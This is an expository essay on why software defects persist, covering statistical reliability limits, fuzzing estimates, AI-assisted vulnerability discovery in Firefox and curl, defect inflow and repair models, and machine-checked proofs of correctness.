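A defect that causes a failure every hour will probably turn up on the first day of testing, and programmers can then repair it, but one that causes a failure every ten years will probably still be there long after release. As testing goes on, the remaining defects are more and more likely to be ones that rarely cause failures. These take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less.

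Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the system for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure, estimated with a statistical model, was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run it nearly twelve times as long, for 74,364 units, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

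Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's software products is the best-known evidence on how often defects cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the defects in his data each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. An estimate like this has to pool the use of many machines, because nobody can watch one computer for that long. Such a defect is practically harmless on a single computer, but it would cause about 1,000 failures a year across five million computers that run all the time.

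Adams also asked whether customers should install repairs before they had any trouble. He found that most of the benefit came from repairing a few defects that were triggered often and found early. For most defects found later, the typical customer did better to wait for a failure before installing the repair. Repairs can introduce new defects, so repairing a defect that would never have caused trouble may do more harm than good.

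*What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) calls Adams's data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine use. Without it, a single report of a defect from one customer would be consistent with almost any trigger rate. Adams's figures describe one company's human-written products from more than forty years ago, and the share of very rare defects could be quite different in AI-written code. The figures still help explain how Hoare could find programs full of errors that did little damage.

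### A limit on the later failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive a limit on how often a program can go on failing, and they don't need to know the trigger rate of any particular defect. Suppose that a defect causes failures at random, at an average rate of r per hour, and that programmers repair it the first time it causes one. It survives t hours of use with probability

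e^(−rt)

A surviving defect goes on causing failures at rate r, and a repaired one causes none. The defect's average contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore

r × e^(−rt)

If r is very low, the defect contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. If r is very high, it also contributes little, because someone has almost certainly repaired it by now. The contribution is greatest where its derivative with respect to r, (1 − rt) × e^(−rt), equals zero. That happens when r is 1/t, and the contribution is then

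1/(et)

No defect can contribute more than this on average, whatever its trigger rate. The contributions add up, so m defects contribute at most

m/(et)

For 1,000 defects and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.037 failures per hour, or one every 27 hours. The table shows what would happen if all 1,000 defects had the same trigger rate.

| Each defect causes a failure once in | Defects remaining after 10,000 hours | The program then fails about once in |
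|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | practically none | practically never |
| 1,000 hours | 0.05 | 22,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 368 | 27 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 905 | 110 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 990 | 1,010 hours |
| 5,000 years | nearly 1,000 | 5 years |

The number of defects left in a program is a poor guide to its reliability unless one also knows something about their trigger rates. The program in the last row still has nearly all its defects and fails about once in five years, while the one in the third row has had almost two thirds of its defects removed and fails nearly every day.

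A program reaches the limit only if every defect has the worst trigger rate for the time the program has been in use. Real trigger rates vary widely. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too pessimistic. The 1,000 defects would then cause a failure about every 115 hours.

Because the limit concerns an average, m can be the expected number of residual defects, pN(1 − d). Whether the generator's mistakes are independent or clustered doesn't affect this limit, although it greatly affects the chance of having no defects at all. In the worked example, 10 defects remain on average after the checks. After 10,000 hours of use, the program fails at most once every 2,700 hours on average. Over the next 10,000 hours, each of these defects has at most a one in four chance of causing its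 first failure, so users should expect no more than two or three defects to do so.

The hours of use can come from many computers. A thousand computers accumulate 10,000 hours in 10 hours, and if every repair reaches all of them at once, each user soon sees very few failures. But more users are there to see failures, so after T calendar hours the limit on the failure rate for all users combined is m/(eT), however many there are. The people who receive the bug reports may therefore notice no improvement when a program becomes popular, even though it is getting more reliable for each user.

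### When the assumptions fail

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that repairing one defect leaves the trigger rates of the others unchanged, that programmers repair each defect as soon as it causes a failure, and that people keep using the program in the same way. Slower repairs raise the limit. For example, if a defect has to cause five failures before programmers find the reason, the limit is five times as high. A bad repair may replace one defect with another, but the new one is subject to the same limit, with t counted from the day of the repair. After long enough use, the replacement makes little difference.

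For some programs, it may take too long to show that the remaining defects rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a safety-critical system worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. New features raise the same problem. If an AI agent rewrites part of a program and leaves 100 defects there, those defects could still cause a failure every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use. If the agent rewrites that part every week, no version gets even 1,000 hours of use.

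The assumption most likely to fail is that use stays the same. Bloch's binary search had so many hours of use in Java's library that the limit on how often its defect caused failures would have been tiny, but those hours were no evidence of how it would handle lists of a billion elements. For a user who searched such a list, the chance of triggering the defect rose from zero to near certainty.

The field data that Bishop and Bloomfield collected fit this theory. In an experiment with a fixed pattern of inputs, most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a bad repair. A telephone switching system sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the minimum. It did worse when engineers installed it at new sites, where people probably used it differently. Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that the switching system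 had 1.5 times as many defects as were already known. Before release, people would have to estimate the number of defects from something like pN(1 − d), so the comparison tests the formula better than it tests anyone's ability to predict reliability that early.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose that a program runs n times without a failure, on inputs like those it will meet in use. If each run fails with probability f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−fn). This falls to 5 percent when fn is about 3. At 95 percent confidence, a clean record therefore supports only the claim that

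f < 3/n

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs each passed a million tests without failing. These results support a failure probability below three in a million for each program, because a program with a higher probability would fail at least once in more than 95 of every 100 runs of a million tests. They don't establish that any of the six was free of defects.

For a program that runs continuously, t hours without a failure support a failure rate below 3/t per hour. A few thousand failure-free hours would satisfy most users of a photo editor, but some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. Supporting that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. The requirement is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about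 a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would have to average ten billion hours between failures. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

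Programmers fix the bugs they find, and each repair should make the program more reliable. Butler and Finelli examined how much this helps, using data from six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure on a given input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but at ten tests a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

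Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees the program run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, that person should give it only a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. Other evidence, such as a simple design or the good record of an earlier version, can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds of evidence and concluded that even together they fell well short of the most demanding requirements.

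Computers have become much faster since these papers appeared. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. However, the simulation may be unrealistic, and the testers may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set one numerical limit for all software, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a vast network of programs. Butler and Finelli likewise found that testing time varies with the system. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing that would take over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second takes 16 days for a system with one input a month.

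These limits apply to what people can demonstrate. A program may be much more reliable than its test record can show, and it may even have no defects. By the earlier arithmetic, a program with 0.01 expected residual defects has a 99 percent chance of having none, in which case it will never fail because of a defect, however long it runs. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating good engineering practice as evidence for the probability that a program has no defects. The difficulty is in justifying an estimate such as 0.01 expected defects.

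### Estimating what the tests have not reached

The 3/n limit is the same for every program that has passed n tests, even if one program did the same thing each time and another was still doing something new every few minutes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes a framework that accounts for this difference, using methods from ecology for estimating how much a collector of rainforest insects has missed. Each test input corresponds to an insect, and its species is whatever behaviour the tester decides to record, such as the path the input takes through the code.

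The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next test will reveal something new as

f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in n tests. If a fuzzer has tried a million random inputs and 50 paths have each occurred once, the chance is about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000.

This works because any one of the million tests can be treated as if it came last. That test would have revealed a new path only if no other test had taken the same path, which means the path occurs exactly once in the set. This is true of 50 of the million tests. If the next test is like the others, its chance of revealing a new path should be about 50 in a million.

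*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) explains that the formula also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error, provided that none has done so yet. This is because the first error would be a new behaviour, though most new behaviours are not errors. The limit of 3/n is usually tighter. Here it is 3 in a million, compared with 50 in a million from the formula. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop testing. If 50,000 paths had each occurred once, one test in 20 would still be revealing a new path, so it would be foolish to stop.

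Böhme tried the method on six open-source programs, using more than eight months of computer time. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of tests grew. This was encouraging because the formula assumes that inputs are chosen independently, while the fuzzer chose them partly according to what earlier inputs had done.

A low estimate means only that the same fuzzer is unlikely to find much more. Some file formats begin with a fixed code, and a program may reject any file that lacks it. A fuzzer that never produces the code could soon stop finding new behaviours while most of the program remains untested. Böhme also warns that the estimate covers only errors the fuzzer can detect. It may trigger a defect that gives an intruder an administrator's powers but record the run as successful.

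In a 1992 passage that Böhme quotes, the computer scientist John Rushby objected to any extrapolation from tested inputs to untested ones. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between those points. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can be right about one input and completely wrong about the next.

Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) gives very simple examples of defects that cause failures only on some inputs. The examples are Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a short table of rules. One machine, with only four internal states, correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but returns 72 when given 63. Wolfram examined all of the roughly four billion machines of this size and found that more than nine million do compute n + 1.

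A defect that first appears at 63 isn't necessarily rare. One of Wolfram's three-state machines is correct from 0 to 14, wrongly returns 20 for 15, and then fails on every sixteenth number. Fifty numbers chosen at random from a large range would expose the defect about 96 percent of the time. A tester who counted up from 0 and stopped before 15 would miss it, just as one who tried Bloch's search only on short lists would miss its bug.

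Wolfram argues that other defects can be arbitrarily rare. In his experiments with simple programs, surprises have sometimes appeared only after billions or trillions of cases. He attributes this to what he calls computational irreducibility, meaning that there is often no quicker way to learn what a program will do than to run it. But he found his machines by searching through every possible table of rules, and he says that bugs in ordinary software are very often simple human slips. Böhme similarly replies to Rushby that anyone can construct a program that defeats the statistics, but typical programs don't resemble it. Wolfram's machines show that even very small programs can surprise their testers, but they don't help estimate how many such surprises there are in code that people or AI systems write for a purpose.

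### Attackers choose the rare inputs

This arithmetic is reassuring only if inputs arrive by chance. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, a defect's trigger rate is the combined probability, per unit of time, of all the inputs that set it off. An attacker who knows one of those inputs can send it every time and cause a failure on every run, even if ordinary users would take 5,000 years to trigger the defect. For example, attackers could trigger Heartbleed whenever they liked by sending a message that overstated its own length. Ordinary use would hardly ever trigger it, because legitimate software doesn't normally send such messages.

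Attackers must first find the defect, and its rarity gives less protection than one might expect. Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), with a calculation quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the same title. He imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours on average. The attacker has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of experts and bug reports from other organisations, but has to find each bug before the attacker does.

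Together, the million bugs cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds about one a year. Suppose the defender tests for ten million hours a year, 10,000 times as many as the attacker. The defender then finds about 10,000 bugs in a year, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is also about 1 percent. To have an even chance of finding that bug, the defender would have to test for 69 years.

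An ordinary user of the same product would see one failure in about six weeks of continuous use, which many people would tolerate. The number of bugs matters far more to the defender. If the product had 1,000 bugs of this kind instead of a million, the attacker would need 1,000 years on average to find the first. A large number of bugs is therefore a more serious problem for security than for everyday reliability, because an attacker can keep finding new ones even if each is too rare to bother users.

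Anderson's calculation is deliberately simple. It treats every bug as useful to the attacker, although many are impossible to exploit, and it models both sides as searching at random and independently. In practice they probably look in many of the same places, which would make the defender more likely to have already found the attacker's bug.

Both sides can also look for defects by reading the code, without waiting for a failure. Someone reading the leap-year function is as likely to notice its defect if it would cause a failure every hour as if it would cause one every billion hours. A defect's trigger rate measures how hard it is to find by running the program, but is much less useful for predicting whether someone who reads the code will find it.

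## What AI bug-finders show about the defects that remain

In 2026 AI systems became good enough at finding bugs to test the argument on real programs. The most informative cases are programs that people had already checked for decades, because earlier tests and reviewers must have missed any old defect an AI system finds there. Unusually detailed accounts of such searches have come from two projects, Firefox and curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. People wrote most of the code in both, so the results show which defects remain in human code after checking.

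### Firefox

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

Mozilla found 271 of April's bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, and fixed them in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 with Mythos, other AI models, and other methods such as fuzzing, each accounting for about a third. Mozilla therefore found roughly four in five of the month's bugs with AI, and outsiders may also have used AI to find some of theirs.

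Some of these bugs were 15 or 20 years old. One appears only when a web page has a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in the space the browser had set aside. Fuzzers had missed it for years. Like Bloch's binary search, the code works until the data become large enough. Triggering one of the 15-year-old bugs required a specific combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser.

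Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on risky code. They read the code and reported whatever looked wrong, but too many of the reports were false, and an engineer needs far longer to refute a false report than a model needs to write one. The new pipeline makes the model demonstrate each bug:

1. Engineers choose files to search, using their own judgement and automatic signals, and the pipeline starts a separate virtual machine for each file.
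2. The model receives an instruction that there is a bug in this part of the code and that it should find it and build a test case.
3. The model runs its test cases on Firefox. A tool called AddressSanitizer reports any misuse of memory.
4. The pipeline discards claims that it can't reproduce and removes duplicates of known bugs.
5. Engineers judge how serious each remaining bug is, write and review a repair, test it and release it.

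According to TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said the pipeline's output has "almost no false positives". That is believable, since a test case that makes the browser misuse memory is hard to dispute. But the method works best on bugs with such a clear symptom. The leap-year function without its century rule never misuses memory, so a model could confirm that defect only by checking the function's output against the correct answer.

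Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla bases this rating on symptoms like misused memory and does not usually build an attack to test it. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker generally needs several bugs to take over a computer. The 180 are therefore possible parts of attacks, and nobody knows how many an attacker could have used.

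Human researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing these prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times without success. The design change had blocked a whole class of attacks, including undiscovered ones.

### The counts since April

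Later figures are harder to compare. Mozilla (2026) listed 40 entries for Firefox 152, released in June, but three were bundles of bugs that its own staff found. Three such bundles in Firefox 150 contained 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each internally found memory bug now gets its own entry. They report that many recent releases have included more security fixes, but warn that the number of entries is not a reliable measure of security.

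Firefox has also moved to faster releases, and Mozilla's list of security advisories shows a new version every two weeks in October and November. Antipov (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, that Mozilla had counted 76 vulnerabilities. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, of which Mozilla had found 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24.

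If every fortnightly release had 76 fixes, the monthly total would be about 165, and with 167 fixes each it would be about 360. These totals are rough, because one release can be unusual and the 76 may have been counted differently. Even the lower total is more than seven times the 2025 average, so there is little sign that the searches are running out of bugs.

OpenAI said in November that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may be in code that developers added after April. If most are older, Mythos missed them, and so did everyone who searched in the meantime.

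### Mozilla's claims

In April, Mozilla claimed that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can soon find them all. It also said it knew of no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos can't. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, told *Wired* that, as far as Mozilla can tell, automated techniques now cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs" (quoted in Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*).

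About two weeks after its first announcement, Mozilla wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox", though it was pleased with the trend. This is compatible with the first announcement, because a tool that can find every kind of bug may still miss many individual bugs. The later remark is more relevant to the fifth step of the argument, which is about individual bugs.

An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that it had found with a newer model, Mythos, and a better pipeline. Anyone who had assumed the first search was nearly complete would have been wrong by a factor of at least 12. This was already a reason for caution in April, because Mozilla had no way of knowing whether the next model would likewise find many bugs that Mythos had missed.

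Any program has a finite number of defects at a given moment, which is consistent with the statistical argument. The claim that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these bugs is stronger. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) supports this claim with evidence from another project. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that AI tools find new instances of familiar kinds of mistakes, and that he has seen none report a novel kind of vulnerability.

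However, Mozilla's engineers already had a working test case when they made this judgement. It is good evidence that humans can recognise such defects, but people failed to find some of them for 15 or 20 years.

Mozilla's optimism depends on people being able to understand Firefox's bugs. It expects this to continue because people designed the browser in modules that a person can reason about. In a footnote, it warns that AI-assisted development could produce code that people no longer understand, and that bugs might then become more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. A search of mostly human-written code can't show whether this will happen.

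### curl

The curl project has about 176,000 lines of C code. Stenberg had good reason to think that few serious defects remained, because other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. In May 2026 he received the results of a Mythos scan, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, but no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

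The next releases show that curl had more vulnerabilities than this result suggested. The project's running totals imply that the June version fixed 18 vulnerabilities, only one of which the Mythos scan had found. Vulnerabilities in curl have usually been in the code for years before anyone reports them, so most of the other 17 were probably there when Mythos scanned it.

Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced 22 more for October, including the first of high severity since 2023. The high-severity flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In theory, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it, but this required so many conditions that a crash was much more likely. A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with the company's new scanning service. If it was already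 in the code in May, the Mythos scan missed a flaw of the kind it had reported as absent.

The difference between curl's one vulnerability and Firefox's 271 is poor evidence about which program is safer. Firefox does far more than curl, and the scans used different methods. The people who scanned curl had AI agents read the code and then checked each finding by reading it again, whereas Mozilla's pipeline ran test cases.

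In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems. Only one was completely wrong, and its proposed repair would have created the vulnerability it described. Nobody had yet analysed another 23 findings that the service had labelled as ordinary bugs.

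By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, although in April Stenberg had guessed that it might publish closer to 50 over the whole year. Eighty-one in 176,000 lines is about 0.46 per thousand. After almost thirty years of testing and review, curl had more than four times as many vulnerabilities per line as the worked example had defects of any kind before any checks.

Most of the bugs that AI tools found in curl mattered little to ordinary users. Stenberg points out that people report a bug when curl does something they didn't expect, while AI tools tend to report problems that no user has run into. Many occur only with odd combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. That would make sense if decades of use had already exposed the defects that are triggered often. The November batch contained nothing above low severity, which may also mean that serious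 flaws in curl are becoming scarcer. But the team had meanwhile raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the shift towards ordinary bugs.

### Two signs of approaching zero

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026), Stenberg proposed two ways to tell whether a project is running out of bugs. One is the age of reported vulnerabilities. If tools have already found nearly all the old ones, new reports should concern recent mistakes. The other is the rate of bug fixes, which should fall as fewer bugs remain. Neither measure had begun to fall for curl, so he concluded that it was not close to zero bugs, though he acknowledged that a single project is weak evidence.

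In late 2024, the median security flaw in curl had been in the code for more than seven years before it was fixed, and the oldest for nearly 25, according to daily.dev's *a twenty five years old curl bug*.

Stenberg's graph shows the average and median age of all vulnerabilities ever reported in curl, so new discoveries change it slowly. If 180 past vulnerabilities had an average age of seven years and the next eight were all brand new, the average would fall only to 6.7 years. An average over the latest discoveries alone would show a change much sooner.

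The rate of repair can mislead in other ways. The table below uses the figures Stenberg publishes with each release, and the June row is the difference between his running totals.

| Release | Days since the last one | Bug fixes | Fixes per day | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 (April) | 49 | 282 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 8.21.0 (June) | 56 | 265 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 8.22.0 (September) | 70 | 302 | 4.3 | 9 |

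By September the project was making about a quarter fewer fixes per day than in April, and security fixes had halved since June. This may not be the start of the fall that Stenberg was waiting for, because in July the maintainers had stopped accepting vulnerability reports so that they could rest. October's release then fixed 22 vulnerabilities after a cycle of only six weeks, and in a little over three weeks that autumn the team made more than 200 bug fixes, about nine a day.

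Both signs are better at showing that a project is far from zero defects than that it is close. If people keep finding ten-year-old vulnerabilities, old ones must remain. But if the only old defects left are ones that no tool can detect, the ages of reported bugs will fall towards zero just as they would if no old defects were left.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

A technique called capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many bugs both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

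Suppose that two finders independently search the same version of a program. The first reports 40 bugs and the second 30, and 12 bugs are on both lists. The second finder therefore found 12 of the first one's 40 bugs, or 30 percent. If it found the same share of all the bugs in the program, its 30 reports are 30 percent of the total, and the total is

(40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the finders reported 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different bugs, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has found.

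This estimate works only if the second finder is no more likely to report the bugs that the first one found than the bugs it missed. Suppose there are 100 bugs, half of them easy and half hard. The first finder catches 70 percent of the easy ones and the second catches 50 percent, but each catches only 10 percent of the hard ones. On average they still report 40 and 30 bugs. The overlap is now 18, because both lists consist mostly of easy bugs. The formula gives a total of 67, which suggests that 15 bugs remain, when 48 actually do.

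Complete blind spots are worse, because they don't change the counts. If the program in the first example also contained 100 bugs that neither finder could ever detect, the lists would still have 40 and 30 entries with 12 in common. The estimate would still be 42 unfound bugs, but the true number would be 142. AI models tend to make the same errors, so an estimate based on two of them is probably too low. A model and a human specialist would make a better pair.

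The estimate can also be too high if the finders look in different places. Firefox 159 shows how this might happen. OpenAI found 41 bugs, none of them a sandbox escape, while Mozilla's staff found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes. Two finders this specialised would share few bugs even if together they had found nearly all of them.

Mozilla's 271 bugs and OpenAI's 81 can't be used in the formula. OpenAI counted only bugs that nobody had disclosed, and Mozilla had already repaired the ones it found in April, so those conditions alone keep the overlap close to zero. A proper estimate would need two teams to search the same frozen version without seeing each other's results. This would cost little for a company with access to several models, and it would be better evidence about the remaining bugs than another record number of fixes.

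### New defects replace the old ones

Even a perfect estimate would soon be out of date, because developers keep adding code. Suppose that they introduce I new defects a month, and that each existing defect has a chance r of being gone a month later because someone found and repaired it. If the program contains S defects, people remove rS of them in a month, and the total stops changing when rS equals I. It settles at

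S = I / r

If a program gains 50 defects a month and loses 5 percent of its existing defects each month, it settles at 1,000 defects. This level doesn't depend on how many bugs people have fixed in the past, and the total returns to it after a temporary burst of fixing. The total can fall permanently only if developers make fewer mistakes or the removal rate permanently rises.

Suppose that a better tool raises the removal rate from 5 to 20 percent and the developers keep making 50 mistakes a month:

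| Month with the new tool | Defects at the start | Removed during the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 850 | 170 |
| 3 | 730 | 146 |
| 6 | 496 | 99 |
| 12 | 314 | 63 |
| Eventually | 250 | 50 |

Four times as many bugs as usual turn up in the first month, although the program is no worse than before. This model predicts a jump like Firefox's in April when a much better finder is used on an old stock of defects. It also predicts that the number of fixes will halve within about six months, but the late October Firefox release shows no sign of that. Newer AI models, more people searching and newly written code could each explain why.

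If developers introduce 50 defects a month, they eventually remove 50 a month whether the monthly removal rate is 5 or 20 percent, because they can't keep removing more than they introduce. Stenberg's repair rate therefore can't fall to zero while developers keep making mistakes, and once it levels off, it doesn't indicate how many defects remain. The age of the defects is more useful, because at that point the average defect survives for 1/r months, where r is the monthly removal rate. That is 20 months at 5 percent and 5 months at 20 percent.

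In curl, a median age of seven years implies that people used to find only about 0.8 percent of the vulnerabilities each month. At that rate, the program would at any time contain as many vulnerabilities as developers introduce in about ten years. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find and that the rates of introduction and discovery had been steady for decades. Still, a backlog of that size makes 81 vulnerabilities in one year less surprising.

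### Whether repair can keep up

A defect stays in the program until somebody repairs it, and the repair can add new defects. If each repair adds b defects on average, the total settles at I / (r(1 − b)). A total that would otherwise be 1,000 becomes about 1,110 if one repair in ten adds a defect, and 2,000 if one in two does. Stenberg says that even the new tools sometimes suggest incomplete or buggy repairs. Some of the patches that came with the November reports were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the repair themselves. He has also noticed that as soon as curl publishes a security fix, many researchers have their AI models search it for omissions. That adds to the maintainers' work, but it should keep b low.

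The number of people available to fix bugs is a more serious limit. If developers introduce 50 defects a month and can fix only 40, the total grows by 10 a month, no matter how good the finders are. Mozilla could call on more than 100 people to write code for its effort, yet it has started rationing its reviewers' time. Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu* reports that since mid-November, outside contributors to Firefox have had to be assigned a bug before submitting a fix, except for a few beginners' tasks, and that Mozilla cites the growing use of AI tools and the burden on reviewers.

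Smaller projects have fewer options. Besides the pause in July, curl's maintainers decided in October that people should report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, partly hoping that more people would help with the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. When he wrote about the November reports, 11 of the bugs they identified were still unfixed. According to Jacobs, Holley also warned that many open-source maintainers lack both access to the AI tools and the capacity to deal with what the tools find.

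A repair also protects nobody until it reaches the computers that run the program. In Firefox, a fix can be visible in the public source code while users still have the vulnerable version. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, describes an experiment in which researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI gave the AI model GLM 5.3 the information available when each version came out. They used the model to build working attacks on six versions by combining several flaws. Firefox at least updates itself on most computers. Stenberg tells of an American power company that found an old copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and asked him to upgrade it. He couldn't, because another program had installed the file, and only that program's makers could safely replace it.

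AI systems that write code affect the other term in the formula, the number of new defects. If that number triples, as the number of pull requests did at the company that He and colleagues studied, the removal rate must also triple to keep the total where it was. That is possible when the rate is 5 percent a month, but a higher starting rate makes it harder, because the rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

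Catching defects before they enter the program is more promising. Mozilla intends to have its pipeline scan each change as it arrives, and curl already uses AI reviewers alongside human ones. Stenberg says the project would merge worse code without the AI reviewers, though it still merges bugs. If such a check stopped 80 percent of new defects, 10 a month would get through instead of 50. If 5 percent of the remaining defects were removed each month, the total would then settle at 200 instead of 1,000. The same model can often both write and check the code, so checking could in principle grow as fast as the code does.

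Defects that every finder misses keep accumulating because their removal rate is zero. If a program gained 50 new defects each month and only one of them were of this kind, it would have 12 such defects after a year and 120 after ten, unless developers happened to delete the faulty code or someone invented a check that could detect them.

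## Whether proofs of correctness escape the argument

Tests, reviewers and AI bug-finders all look for defects and can miss some. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof.

### How a machine-checked proof works

A machine-checked proof involves four things:

1. The specification states, in a precise mathematical language, what the program must do.
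2. The code is the program itself.
3. The proof derives, step by step, that the code meets the specification for every input.
4. The proof checker is a small program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

The specification for a leap-year function might be that a year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 400, or divisible by 4 but not by 100. Here is a version of the function with the century rule:

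```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The proof has only three cases. If 400 divides the year, then 4 does too, and the function returns true, as it should. If 100 divides the year but 400 doesn't, both conditions in the brackets are false and the function returns false, which is also right. If 100 doesn't divide the year, the part in brackets is true, so the function and the specification both depend only on whether 4 divides the year. Every year belongs to one of these cases, so no individual year needs to be tested.

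A correctness proof for the earlier function, which omits the century rule, would have to show that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. That is false for 1900, so no valid proof exists, and the checker rejects every attempt.

Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is very hard. De Moura says Lean's checker, which he calls the kernel, is a few thousand lines of code. The physicist Max Tegmark says 300 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker.

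Tegmark (2025) points out in *Provably Safe AI* that a person can therefore rely on code and proofs that are too long to read. De Moura likewise says that people have to trust only the checker, not the AI system that wrote the proof or anything else.

### Why mistakes stop accumulating

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. If one line in 10,000 were wrong, a proof of that length would contain 1,700 wrong lines on average, but Lean's checker rejects a proof if even one step is invalid. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and said the next day that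 it had "full confidence" in the result.

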